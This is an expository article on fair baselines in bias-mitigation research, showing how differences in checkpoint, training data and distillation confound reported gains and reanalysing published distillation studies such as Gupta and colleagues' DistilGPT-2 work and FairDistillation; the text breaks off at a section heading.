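# Fair comparison in bias-mitigation studies: separating a fairness intervention from differences in checkpoint, training data and distillation

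## What a comparison with a baseline is meant to show

Bias mitigation is the attempt to make a machine-learning model treat social groups more equally by changing its training data, training procedure or output. Researchers usually test a proposed method by applying it to a model and comparing that model's bias score (the number a benchmark gives for unequal or stereotyped treatment of groups) with the score of a baseline, a model without the method. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, reviewed 341 publications on classifiers for tabular data and found 308 that compared a method with at least one alternative. In 254 of these, the alternatives included the original model without any fairness method. Hort and colleagues treat this comparison as the minimum requirement, since a method that cannot improve on an ordinary model does not mitigate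 bias.

A comparison with a baseline works like any controlled experiment. If the two models differ only in the intervention, the change meant to reduce bias, then the intervention explains any difference in their scores, apart from chance. Any other difference that can affect the score is a confound. Training a small tabular classifier twice to avoid confounds takes little compute. Doing the same with a large language model can take a great deal, and some published studies compare models with different histories. Those histories can diverge at several points during development.

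### From random weights to a finished model

A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how far the output is from a target. The target is a picture's label for an image classifier, and the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text for most language models. The weights at the start of a training run are its initialisation. In the simplest case, they are random values determined by a number called the seed. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights that can be used or trained further.

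*K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a recent family of open models, describes development as a sequence of stages, each starting from the previous stage's checkpoint. Pretraining comes first and gives the model most of its knowledge, from web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. Many current models then go through midtraining, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as an intermediate phase on more specialised data, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than the fine-tuning that follows. Fine-tuning, or more broadly post-training, adapts the model to particular tasks or to conversation. Researchers can also do continued pretraining, where they train a pretrained checkpoint on new text with the same kind of objective.

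Pretraining does not have to start from random weights. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes copying the compatible part of the predecessor's weights into the new model, training it on about 12 trillion tokens, and merging four intermediate checkpoints into the final pretrained model. The new model therefore started with whatever its predecessor had learned about social groups.

Distillation is an optional step in which a student model trains to match the output probabilities or generated text of a teacher model, usually a larger one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the classic account, with image classifiers among their examples. A good classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times higher than the one for a carrot. Such ratios hold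 information that the bare label "BMW" lacks. To bring them out, Hinton and colleagues soften the probabilities. If z_i is the raw score for class i, its probability becomes

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where T is the temperature, and a higher T gives a flatter distribution. The student trains to match the teacher's softened probabilities and, with a lower weight, to predict the correct labels.

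"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test on handwritten digits in which a large network made 67 errors and a smaller, unregularised one made 146. When the smaller network, with the same architecture, was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities, it made 74 errors. Distillation alone can evidently change a model's behaviour a good deal, so if researchers distil only one of the two models in a comparison, the difference they measure includes the effect of distillation.

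For language models, Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, write the standard loss as a sum over the positions t in a text:

loss = Σ_t [ CE(P_student(· | x_<t), x_t) + KL(P_student(· | x_<t) ‖ P_teacher(· | x_<t)) ].

Here x_<t is the text so far and x_t is the next token. The cross-entropy, CE, is minus the logarithm of the probability the student gave x_t. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the student's and teacher's probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. Hinton and colleagues use the teacher's probabilities as the target of a cross-entropy, which amounts to using a KL divergence with its two arguments reversed. The word "distillation" therefore does not refer to a single training objective, and distillation does not always use the teacher's probabilities. *Towards a Small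 Language Model Lifecycle Framework* (2025) distinguishes white-box distillation, which uses the teacher's internal signals, from black-box distillation, which uses only its observable outputs.

### Where an intervention can enter

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) sorts bias-mitigation methods by the stage at which they intervene. Pre-processing methods change the training data or the prompts. In-training methods change the loss, the architecture or the choice of weights to update. Intra-processing methods change how a trained model picks its next word, without further training, and post-processing methods rewrite the finished text. Researchers can also intervene during distillation, for example by evening out the teacher's probabilities for "he" and "she" before the student is trained to match them.

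The right baseline depends on the stage at which a method is applied. A method that works on a finished model leaves the weights unchanged, so it should be compared with the same checkpoint without the method, which takes almost no extra compute. A method that changes the data or the loss needs a second training run without the change, and this run takes more compute the earlier the method is applied.

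Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), a pre-processing method that recurs throughout this literature, adds copies of training sentences in which words for one group replace those for another. In an example from *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019), "the woman cleaned the kitchen" is copied as "the man cleaned the kitchen", and the model trains on both. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) defines the method formally. Given a dataset D of inputs x with correct answers y, and a swapping rule c, the augmented dataset is D ∪ {(c(x), y)}. The answer y stays the same because an unbiased model should treat both versions alike. The rule does not swap words that refer to a named person, such as "queen" in a sentence about Queen Elizabeth. Lu and colleagues tested CDA on a coreference model, a system that decides which words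 in a text refer to the same person. The average difference between its scores for linking an occupation to "he" and to "she" fell from 3.00 to 1.03, with accuracy practically unchanged.

Even with a method as simple as counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), researchers must decide what to hold equal between the treated model and the baseline. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes one-sided CDA, which uses only the swapped sentences for further training, from two-sided CDA, which also keeps the originals. The two-sided form enlarges the corpus, so the treated model gets more training steps if both models make the same number of passes through their data, and the baseline repeats its text more often if both take the same number of steps. Counterfactual data substitution, a variant from Hall Maudslay and colleagues,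 keeps the amount of text constant by swapping gendered text at random with probability one half instead of duplicating it.

### What the scores measure

Bias scores come in a few main kinds, and their scales differ.

Sentence-pair scores compare the probabilities a model gives to two versions of a sentence. *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) has 1,508 pairs that differ only in the group named, such as a remark of surprise at a discovery by an astrophysicist who is female in one version and male in the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotyping sentence the higher probability, and 50 is ideal. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) offers a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated option, and its stereotype score also has an ideal of 50. A model that chose at random would score 50 too, so *StereoSet* adds a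 language modelling score to keep a poor model from passing as fair. This is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks a meaningful option above the unrelated one. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (2023) cites an audit that judged only 3% of the CrowS-Pairs samples admissible, and more recent work often uses a revised version of the dataset.

Embedding association tests compare the vectors a model uses to represent words. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) illustrates the best-known one, the Word Embedding Association Test, with mathematical words ("algebra", "geometry") and artistic words ("poetry", "symphony"). The test takes each word's average similarity to a set of male words and subtracts its average similarity to a set of female words. The score is the mean of these differences for the mathematical words minus the mean for the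 artistic words, divided by the standard deviation across both groups. A score of zero means no association.

Polarity scores are calculated from generated text. Gupta and colleagues had models continue sentence openings about professions, then labelled each text male or female if its wording clearly leaned one way. For a profession group with m male and f female texts, their equitability ratio is the smaller of m/f and f/m. A higher ratio is better, and 1 is ideal.

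For classifiers, the usual fairness scores are gaps in error rates between groups. Suppose a system predicts people's professions from their biographies and recognises 80% of the male surgeons but 70% of the female ones. Its true-positive-rate gap is ten points, while equality of opportunity requires a gap of zero. Equalized odds also requires equal false-positive rates.

A model can improve on one of these scores without improving on the others. Gallegos and colleagues report that embedding scores relate weakly or inconsistently to bias in actual tasks, and Gupta and colleagues found that their models that generated less polarised text were no fairer at classifying professions. A comparison therefore supports a conclusion only about the score it used, and a wider claim needs more scores.

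### The reported gap and its two parts

Let A and B be two starting points. They may differ in initial weights, in the text already used for training, in whether anyone distilled them, or in all of these. Write Y(start, intervention) for the bias score of the resulting model, with 0 for "no intervention" and 1 for "intervention". Suppose a study treats a model that started from B and compares it with an untreated model that started from A. The gap it reports is Y(B,1) − Y(A,0). Adding and subtracting Y(B,0) gives

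Y(B,1) − Y(A,0) = [Y(B,1) − Y(B,0)] + [Y(B,0) − Y(A,0)].

The first bracket is the effect of the intervention from start B. The second is the starting-point effect, which is the difference the study would have found with no intervention. The identity is arithmetic and holds for any score. Both brackets contain Y(B,0), the score of the matched baseline, so a study that never trained or tested that model cannot separate the two effects.

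The numbers in this table are invented. They imitate a sentence-pair score on which lower is better down to 50.

| Invented case | Y(A,0) | Y(B,0) | Y(B,1) | Reported gap | Intervention effect | Starting-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit inflated | 64 | 60 | 58 | −6 | −2 | −4 |
| Benefit hidden | 64 | 68 | 64 | 0 | −4 | +4 |
| Harm reported as benefit | 64 | 58 | 60 | −4 | +2 | −6 |

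In the first row, two thirds of the apparent improvement existed before the method was applied. In the second, a useful method looks worthless because it was applied to a more biased starting model. The last row is the most problematic because the method made things worse, yet the results would still appear to support using it.

The starting-point effect is not necessarily small. When Nangia and colleagues (2020) tested three language models without any mitigation, CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 60.5 for BERT to 67.0 for ALBERT. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that bias scores take shape early in pretraining and vary with the seed and the mix of training data, more for some types of bias than for others.

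The same difficulty arises in other fields. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) investigates whether post-training makes language models invent more references. Companies that offer a model only through a paid interface do not release its base version, so among such models post-training is, in the study's term, collinear with model identity. More testing on the same models would not separate the two. The study's main tests therefore use openly released model families that include both the base checkpoint and later ones.

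### When the effect depends on the start

A matched baseline supplies Y(B,0) and so isolates the intervention effect from B. It does not follow that the method would do the same from A. Return to the first row of the table, where the method took B from 60 to 58, and suppose that it would have taken A from 64 to 57. The effect is −2 from one start and −7 from the other. Statisticians call this an interaction, and its size is the difference between the two effects:

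[Y(B,1) − Y(B,0)] − [Y(A,1) − Y(A,0)].

Here it is +5 points. Interactions should be expected in this setting, if only because a model with a stronger stereotyped association has more of it to remove.

Yahia and colleagues tested a filter that keeps only the top tenth of documents by a quality rating. On one web corpus, the model trained on the filtered version scored 3.70 points higher on CrowS-Pairs than the model trained on the unfiltered version. On another corpus, it scored 1.85 points lower. On StereoSet, filtering raised the score for both corpora, by 2.00 and 1.00 points. The filter is not a bias intervention. Each figure also compares single training runs, so chance may explain part of the reversal. Still, it would be rash to assume that an effect found on one corpus will have the same sign on another.

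Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern. One of their methods for adjusting the teacher's probabilities, used without counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), made a small distilled student more equitable than their untreated student. When they applied it to the larger GPT-2 small, the resulting model was less equitable than the original. But the second comparison also includes some further training, so it does not isolate an interaction between the method and the model.

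A single matched pair can show that a method worked from one starting point. To support a general claim about the method, a study needs matched pairs from several starting points, and it needs to report both the average effect and the spread.

### Which baseline answers which question

None of this makes the unmatched comparison useless. It answers a different question from the one usually asked of it.

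To test whether a method causes the reduction, a researcher needs Y(B,1) − Y(B,0), so the baseline must have the same starting point, data, training length and settings as the treated model. For an intervention in the pretraining data of a model the size of Solar Open 2, this would require a second training run over trillions of tokens, which partly explains why people use a public checkpoint instead.

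A hospital or software company that wants to know whether a finished model is better than the one people now use needs Y(B,1) − Y(A,0), where A is whatever led to the model in use. It makes no difference to users whether the lower score came from the intervention, better data or a lucky random seed. Matching the starting points would be a mistake here, because the matched baseline may be a model that nobody would deploy.

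In the first row of the table, the company that replaces its old model with the new one gains six points. A developer who reads the same result and adds the method to another model built like B should expect to gain about two.

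## Two distillation studies and their baselines, with the numbers

Two studies from 2022 tried to reduce gender bias during distillation, and both compared their student models with an existing public distilled model. Gupta and colleagues used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. *Fair Distillation* (Delobelle and Berendt, 2022) used BERT, a Google model from 2018, and a Dutch model of similar design. These models are now obsolete, so their absolute scores are only of historical interest. The studies are still useful because their tables contain enough scores to estimate how much of each improvement came from the intervention.

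### Merging the teacher's predictions

In ordinary distillation, the student model learns its teacher's gender associations. If the teacher gives "nurse" a higher probability after "She works as a" than after "He works as a", the distillation loss pushes the student towards the same difference. Gupta and colleagues therefore make a copy of each training text with the gendered words swapped, run the teacher on both versions, and train the student on the merged next-token probabilities.

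They tried four ways of merging. Let z be the teacher's log-probability for a token in the original context and z′ its log-probability in the swapped context. The merged value z″ is one of the following, rescaled so that the probabilities again sum to one:

- max: z″ = max(z, z′)
- mean: z″ = (z + z′) / 2
- expMean: z″ = log((exp(z) + exp(z′)) / 2)
- swap: z″ = z′

In an invented example, the teacher gives "nurse" a probability of 8% after "She works as a" and 2% after "He works as a". Before rescaling, the max rule gives 8% in both contexts, expMean gives the ordinary average, 5%, and mean, which averages logarithms, gives 4%. Swap gives 2% after "She" and 8% after "He", so it reverses the teacher's association instead of removing it.

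Merging affects only the part of the loss that compares the student with the teacher. The other part still trains the student to predict the next token of real text, where most nurses may be women, so Gupta and colleagues also use counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which changes both parts. About 78% of the training sequences contained gendered words that their word lists could swap. They checked 500 swapped texts by hand and found errors in 22, mostly mismatches such as a man's name followed by "she".

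Gupta and colleagues calculated the equitability ratio, on which 1 is ideal, from 10,195 sentence openings covering 18 groups of professions. A student distilled without any intervention averaged 0.492. Merging alone raised this to between 0.499 (mean) and 0.587 (swap), and CDA alone raised it to 0.748. CDA combined with the max rule reached 0.901. This gain of 0.409 exceeds the sum of the separate gains, 0.073 for max and 0.256 for CDA. A likely reason is that correcting only one part of the loss still lets the other part pass on the bias, which is how Gupta and colleagues explain a similar pattern in a larger model.

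### The ancestry of each model

Gupta and colleagues measured these gains against a student they trained themselves. They also tested Hugging Face's publicly available DistilGPT-2, a six-layer student of GPT-2. Its training data and settings differed from theirs, so they distilled a second DistilGPT-2 with their own procedure and no intervention. The table gives the history of each model compared below. GPT2-small, the twelve-layer teacher, has about 124 million weights. OpenWebText is an open reproduction of the web text on which OpenAI trained GPT-2.

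| Model | Layers | Starting point | Training from there | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public DistilGPT-2 | 6 | Hugging Face's finished model | None by the study; Hugging Face had distilled it on all of OpenWebText | None |
| Retrained DistilGPT-2 | 6 | Every second layer of GPT2-small | Distillation on 10% of OpenWebText | None |
| Treated DistilGPT-2 | 6 | Every second layer of GPT2-small | Distillation on 10% of OpenWebText, plus swapped copies | Merged teacher probabilities and CDA |
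| Fine-tuned DistilGPT-2 | 6 | Public DistilGPT-2 | Next-token prediction on original and swapped texts, no teacher | CDA |
| Treated GPT2-small | 12 | GPT2-small | Distillation on original and swapped texts, with GPT2-small as teacher | Merged teacher probabilities and CDA |
| Fine-tuned GPT2-small | 12 | GPT2-small | Next-token prediction on original and swapped texts, no teacher | CDA |

The retrained DistilGPT-2 is close to a matched baseline for the treated model because both have the same initial weights, sample of text and settings. However, CDA enlarges the training set. If the three epochs, or passes through the data, included the swapped copies, the treated model received about 78% more updates than its baseline. The student with CDA alone predicted ordinary text about as well as the retrained one, so the extra updates had little effect on its general language ability. Their effect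 on bias is unknown.

The public DistilGPT-2 is much further from a match. It trained on ten times as much text, with other settings.

### Splitting the gap to the public model

With results for all three students, we can split the gap between the treated and public models into the part due to retraining (the starting-point effect) and the part due to the intervention. The next table shows this split for seven of the scores that Gupta and colleagues report, using the model that combines CDA with the max rule.

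| Score (better direction) | Public | Retrained | Treated | Treated minus public | Due to retraining | Due to intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial variance in regard (lower) | 0.318 | 0.258 | 0.222 | −0.096 | −0.060 | −0.036 |
| Embedding test 6, career and family (nearer 0) | 0.584 | 0.314 | 0.532 | −0.052 | −0.270 | +0.218 |
| Embedding test 7, mathematics and arts (nearer 0) | 0.114 | 0.311 | 0.352 | +0.238 | +0.197 | +0.041 |
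| Embedding test 8, science and arts, absolute size (nearer 0) | 0.078 | 0.065 | 0.260 | +0.182 | −0.013 | +0.195 |
| Profession equitability, average (higher) | 0.508 | 0.492 | 0.901 | +0.393 | −0.016 | +0.409 |
| Profession equitability, worst group (higher) | 0.199 | 0.237 | 0.713 | +0.514 | +0.038 | +0.476 |
| Perplexity (lower) | 39.25 | 40.88 | 41.73 | +2.48 | +1.63 | +0.85 |

The first row comes from a smaller experiment on race, for which Gupta and colleagues swapped names and other words associated with four groups in the United States. A classifier then labelled the generated texts according to whether they portrayed a person favourably or unfavourably, and the score is the spread across the groups in the ratio of favourable to unfavourable texts. The treated model beats the public one by 0.096. But 0.060 of that, about five eighths, was already there in the retrained model, which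 had received no intervention. (The treated figure is from the last row of the published table. Its label says that the model had no augmentation, which repeats the label of an earlier row and is probably a misprint.)

Even the remaining three eighths are doubtful. The column is headed "variance", but its figures match the standard deviation of the four ratios, which shrinks when all the ratios shrink together. The average ratio was 1.60 for the public model, 1.32 for the retrained one and 1.12 for the treated one. The standard deviation divided by the average is about 0.20 for all three. The texts became less favourable about every group, and the gaps between groups narrowed in proportion. The ratio for Asian Americans, the highest of the four, was 1.55 times the ratio for Hispanic Americans, the lowest, in the public model and 1.61 times in the treated one. Gupta and colleagues point out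 that the public models vary more across races than their retrained one, and they describe the improvement from their method as not substantial.

The choice of baseline reverses the result on embedding test 6, which measures how strongly a model associates men's names with careers and women's names with family. The test pools results over many sentences because GPT-2's vector for a word depends on context. The treated model scores 0.532, slightly better than the public model's 0.584 but much worse than the retrained model's 0.314. A study that used only the public model as a baseline could have reported a small benefit, while the matched comparison with the retrained model points to harm.

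Test 7, which pairs mathematical and artistic words with male and female ones, has the opposite problem. The treated model looks considerably more biased than the public one, but retraining accounts for 0.197 of the 0.238 increase, so a reader comparing only these two would blame the method for a difference it mostly didn't cause. The two untreated students differ by 0.270 on test 6 and by 0.197 on test 7, in opposite directions, and these embedding scores are single figures without error bars, so some of this may be noise rather than a systematic effect of the training data.

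The imperfect baseline doesn't threaten the main result, because the intervention has such a large effect on the score it was designed to improve. The two untreated students have almost the same average profession equitability, at 0.508 and 0.492, and the treated model scores far higher than both. The effect of the intervention is about 25 times the effect of the starting point. The pattern is the same for the worst-treated group of professions. The baseline is a problem for the side results, where the effects are small and the differences between baselines are about as large.

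Perplexity, in the last row, measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The treated model's perplexity is 2.48 higher than the public model's, and about two thirds of that increase comes from retraining on a tenth of the data. An unmatched baseline can therefore overstate a method's drawbacks as well as its benefits.

### The fine-tuned rival

Gupta and colleagues also compared debiasing during distillation with distilling first and debiasing afterwards. For the second approach, they fine-tuned the public DistilGPT-2 on original and swapped texts with the ordinary next-token loss.

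The two six-layer models therefore began from different weights. An appendix discloses this and says that the fine-tuned model is "slightly advantaged" in perplexity because Hugging Face had distilled its starting checkpoint on all the data. It explains the choice on the grounds that someone who fine-tunes for fairness in practice would start with a finished distilled model. This is sensible for comparing two complete procedures, but it leaves open whether a difference in fairness comes from the procedure or from the checkpoint.

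The disclosure covers only perplexity, not fairness. The starting scores only roughly indicate whether the rival also had an advantage in fairness. The public model scored slightly higher than the retrained one on average equitability (0.508 against 0.492) but lower on the worst group (0.199 against 0.237). Neither difference shows how well each checkpoint would respond to debiasing. Distilling on ten times as much text might make a checkpoint's gender associations harder to change, or it might help the checkpoint adapt to the swapped sentences.

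The twelve-layer models offer a partial check, because there both methods started from the same GPT2-small checkpoint.

| Score | Six layers, different starts: treated | Six layers, different starts: fine-tuned | Twelve layers, same start: treated | Twelve layers, same start: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average equitability (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.869 | 0.884 | 0.899 |
| Worst group (higher is better) | 0.713 | 0.632 | 0.687 | 0.673 |
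| Perplexity (lower is better) | 41.73 | 41.63 | 27.61 | 28.56 |

The treated model leads the baseline on average equitability by 0.032 when the two models have different starting points, but trails it by 0.015 when they have the same one. These figures are too weak to conclude that the lead came from the starting point and disappeared when the starting points matched.

The first difficulty is that the number of layers changed along with the starting point. Distillation also has a different role in the two cases. A student built from every second layer of its teacher has lost much of the teacher's ability, and the teacher's probabilities help to restore it. When GPT2-small is its own teacher, it has no lost ability to restore, and the teacher's probabilities mainly keep it from drifting too far. The merged probabilities could easily help more in the first case than in the second, whatever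 the starting checkpoint.

The small size of the differences is another problem. The error bars on average equitability run from about 0.012 to 0.019 for these four models. They cover five evaluation runs, each using new texts sampled from the same finished weights. The researchers did not retrain the models with new seeds, so the error bars leave out variation between training runs, which could be larger than a gap of 0.015 or 0.032. The treated model leads on worst-group scores at both sizes, though by only 0.014 at twelve layers, where the error bars are 0.040 and 0.055.

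Gupta and colleagues describe the two twelve-layer models as similarly fair and base their argument on the treated model's lower perplexity, which is a reasonable reading. For the six-layer models, they claim better equitability at similar perplexity. If anything, "similar perplexity" understates the treated model's result, because the rival's perplexity was 1.63 lower at the start and only 0.10 lower at the end. Supporting the claim of better equitability would require models that the study did not train.

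One of these would apply the treated distillation to the public DistilGPT-2, so that both methods worked on the same checkpoint. Another would fine-tune the retrained DistilGPT-2 on swapped texts, so that the two-step procedure also used only a tenth of the corpus. Repeating each with several training seeds would show whether a difference of 0.032 is unusual. The computing time would have been moderate, since an epoch took five to eight hours on eight graphics processors and three epochs come to about a day at most.

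The twelve-layer comparison with the original GPT2-small also lacks a control. A copy of GPT2-small given the same further training, but without swapped texts or merged probabilities, would show how much of the rise in average equitability (from 0.561 to 0.884) and perplexity (from 25.17 to 27.61) is due to the method. Given the six-layer results, the method probably accounts for nearly all of the rise in equitability, but its share of the rise in perplexity is harder to guess.

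### FairDistillation and the public DistilBERT

Delobelle and Berendt had much the same idea for BERT, a different type of model that learns by filling in blanks. Given "___ is a doctor", BERT assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, with a higher one for "He" than for "She". Their method, FairDistillation, replaces the teacher's probabilities for "He" and "She" with their average in every sentence before the student trains on the teacher's output. The student also learns from the original text with the ordinary fill-in-the-blank loss, which the researchers left uncorrected because they thought the context might carry useful information.

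For English, they compare the original BERT, the public DistilBERT and their own treated student. DistilBERT is the distilled version of BERT, as DistilGPT-2 is of GPT-2. Both students have six layers and 66 million weights, but they differ in two other respects.

One difference is initialisation. DistilBERT started from layers copied from its teacher, as did the later model by Gupta and colleagues. Delobelle and Berendt started from random weights to avoid accidentally transferring problematic correlations. If that worry is justified, the random start may itself reduce bias. It could reasonably count as part of the method, but then a lower score does not show that the averaging rule works.

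The training text also differs. *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that BERT and DistilBERT both learned from Wikipedia and a collection of books. By 2022 the book collection was no longer publicly available, so Delobelle and Berendt substituted part of OSCAR, a corpus of web pages. They acknowledge the mismatch and accept it for the sake of reproducibility. Web pages and novels can differ a good deal in how often doctors and nurses are men or women.

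Their main English bias measure is the log probability bias score. It starts from the probability of a word such as "He" in the blank and divides this by the probability of the same word when the profession is hidden too:

association(He) = log [ P(He | "___ is a doctor") / P(He | "___ is a ___") ].

The score is the association for "He" minus the association for "She". Dividing by the second probability corrects for the fact that "He" may be more likely than "She" in any sentence. Zero means the profession makes no difference, and positive values mean stereotyped associations. The test professions were the job titles of the 1,000 highest-paid entries in a salary dataset, with duplicates removed.

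Their second measure is a modified version of DisCo, a test that changes the person in a sentence and compares the words the model predicts. For Dutch they add the mean ranking difference, which is how many places higher or lower, on average, the model ranks "she" than "he" as the subject of a sentence about a profession. A negative value means the model ranks "he" higher.

| Score | Teacher | Plain distilled student | FairDistillation student |
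|---|---|---|---|
| English, log probability bias score | 1.16 | −0.27 | −0.16 |
| English, modified DisCo | −0.48 | −0.55 | 0.25 |
| Dutch, mean ranking difference | −7.47 | −6.66 | −3.98 |
| Dutch, log probability bias score | 1.13 | −0.45 | 1.14 |
| Dutch, modified DisCo | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.08 |

In the first row, the size of the bias falls from 1.16 in the teacher to 0.16 with FairDistillation. It is 0.27 in DistilBERT, which had no debiasing, so plain distillation accounts for 0.89 of the total fall of 1.00. The remaining 0.11 includes the effects of random initialisation and the change of corpus as well as the intervention. Delobelle and Berendt note that distillation in itself already reduces these correlations. They suggest that it may act as a kind of regularisation, a constraint that keeps a model from fitting every pattern in its data, and leave the question to future work.

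The second English score is harder to use because the table caption and the text conflict. According to the caption, lower DisCo values are better, which would make the treated student, at 0.25, the most biased of the three. According to the text, bias fell on every measure, which is true only if bias is the absolute value of the score. If lower values are better, plain distillation reduced bias slightly and the intervention increased it. If values closer to zero are better, plain distillation increased bias slightly and the intervention more than reversed the increase. The second reading is more natural for a difference between two groups, and it fits the paper's conclusion.

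Separating the effect of the averaging rule from the other differences would have required one more English model, a randomly initialised student distilled on the same OSCAR text from an uncorrected teacher. Training it would have taken about another 210 hours on four GPUs, since the first run took three epochs of 70 hours each. That is a considerable addition for a study that presents its low compute requirements as an advantage.

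### The better matched Dutch comparison

The Dutch comparison is much closer. The teacher is RobBERT, and the plain student is RobBERTje, an earlier distilled version by Delobelle, Berendt and a colleague. The treated student also has 74 million weights and was trained on a similar one-gigabyte portion of the teacher's corpus. The two students may still have differed in their initial weights, but they don't have the difference in corpus that complicates the English result.

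The metrics give conflicting results for the method. The mean ranking difference improves on the teacher's by 3.49 places. FairDistillation accounts for most of that, 2.68 places, and plain distillation for the other 0.81. By magnitude, the DisCo score also favours the FairDistillation student, at 0.08 against 0.41 for the plainly distilled one.

The log probability bias score gives the opposite result. The treated student scores 1.14, nearly the same as the teacher's 1.13, while plain distillation lowered the score to −0.45. The method appears to have had no effect when compared with the teacher, but to have brought the stereotyped associations back when compared with the plain student.

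Delobelle and Berendt attribute this to how the score works. Averaging "he" and "she" corrects the model's general preference for "he", but the score divides that preference out by design, so it does not reflect the improvement. It measures the association with particular professions, which the student can still learn from the uncorrected text. They add that such an association is not always undesirable in Dutch, because some profession names have a grammatical gender. The explanation is plausible for the treated student, but it does not account for the plain student's −0.45 or the low English score that the same method produced. With one student of each kind, the difference between the languages could also be partly chance.

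The paper's most vivid Dutch result compares the treated student with its teacher, RobBERT, so it includes any effect of distillation itself. RobBERT ranked "she" above "he" for one profession, and the student trained with FairDistillation did so for 15. A brief French trial has the same limitation because it had no plain student. Its bias score went from 1.99 for the teacher to −0.85 for the treated student. Plain distillation moved this score by about 1.5 points in English and Dutch, so it could account for a large part of the French change.

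The treated student fell further behind its baseline in English than in Dutch. In English it reached 85.5% accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive, against 92.8% for DistilBERT, and scored 38.5 against 51.3 on a test of grammatical acceptability. These gaps can't be attributed to the fairness method alone, because the treated student also began from random weights, learned from a different corpus, and was fine-tuned on 20,000 film-review examples where the others had 25,000. In Dutch, where the students were nearly alike, the treated one scored 92.1% on book reviews and the plain one 92.5%. They were level or within a point on the other three Dutch tasks, so the averaging rule itself probably lowers scores very little.

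### Baselines in later work

Some studies of distillation and bias from 2025 and 2026 include a matched control, while others compare a distilled model only with the model it came from.

*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) has the most careful design of these studies. For each of several debiasing methods, the researchers trained models of a given size with and without a teacher, and repeated every experiment with three seeds. This isolates the effect of distillation in a way that neither of the 2022 studies could. On the text datasets, having a teacher changed accuracy on the hard test examples by at most about one point in either direction. However, they studied bias in the statistical sense, where a model relies on a misleading shortcut in its data, so the results do not carry over directly to the treatment of social groups.

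Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025) study social bias in *Reasoning Towards Fairness*. They used distillation through generated text: a large reasoning model answered reading-comprehension questions, and they fine-tuned smaller models on the written reasoning that led to correct answers. They tested the models on BBQ, a set of questions about social groups. In BBQ's ambiguous questions, the passage does not contain the answer, so the correct response is that the answer can't be determined, rather than the stereotyped person. The share of correct answers for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was as follows.

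| BBQ questions | Original model | Fine-tuned on answers only | Fine-tuned on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, ambiguous | 15.78 | 71.29 | 75.82 |
| Religion, ambiguous | 12.45 | 68.96 | 90.17 |
| Nationality, ambiguous | 15.33 | 72.51 | 82.47 |
| Age, unambiguous | 77.79 | 63.83 | 93.26 |

The middle column is the most useful because it shows a control, the same original model fine-tuned on correct answers from the same reading-comprehension dataset without any reasoning. On ambiguous questions about age, the reasoning-trained model gained 60 points over the original, but the control gained 55.5. The control probably just learned to use the reply that the fine-tuning prompt specified for the dataset's unanswerable questions. The benefit of reasoning is clearer for religion, where the reasoning-trained model scored 21 points above the control, and for unambiguous questions about age,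 where it improved while the control got worse. The match is imperfect because filtering out incorrect reasoning may have left the reasoning-trained model with a different selection of questions.

Kabra and colleagues also report that their models outperform DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models. The comparison is not matched, because the DeepSeek models had different training data and received different prompts. It proves little about reasoning, since the control, which used no reasoning, also beat DeepSeek's Llama-based model on ambiguous questions about age, by 71.29 to 42.50.

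Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, calculated a small correction to the weights of an already distilled student and compared the student before and after applying it. Both versions share the same initialisation and distillation, so neither factor can explain the difference between them. For students of GPT-2, their measure of ethical judgement improved by 5.3% to 8.6% and their measure of truthfulness by 1.6% to 4.8%, while perplexity rose by at most 1.6%. They did not measure bias between groups.

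The original model is a weaker baseline when the intervention involves a full round of training. *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods* (2026) reports distilled versions of three models that accept speech. For two of them, 86.3% and 83.8% of the distilled checkpoints scored worse on gender bias than the original. The best few checkpoints, ranked by the same bias score, were slightly better than the original. Choosing the best of many checkpoints by the same score used to report results will usually produce some improvement, even if the method has no effect. A fair baseline would be an equally large set of checkpoints distilled without the intervention, with the best few chosen in the same way.

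## How far bias scores differ between models that received no mitigation

Each distillation study includes only one or two student models that received no mitigation, too few to tell how much a model's starting point usually affects its bias score. Families of openly released models give a better estimate. Some developers publish intermediate checkpoints from a training run, and others repeat the run with new seeds or train the same architecture on different text.

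### How early the scores take shape

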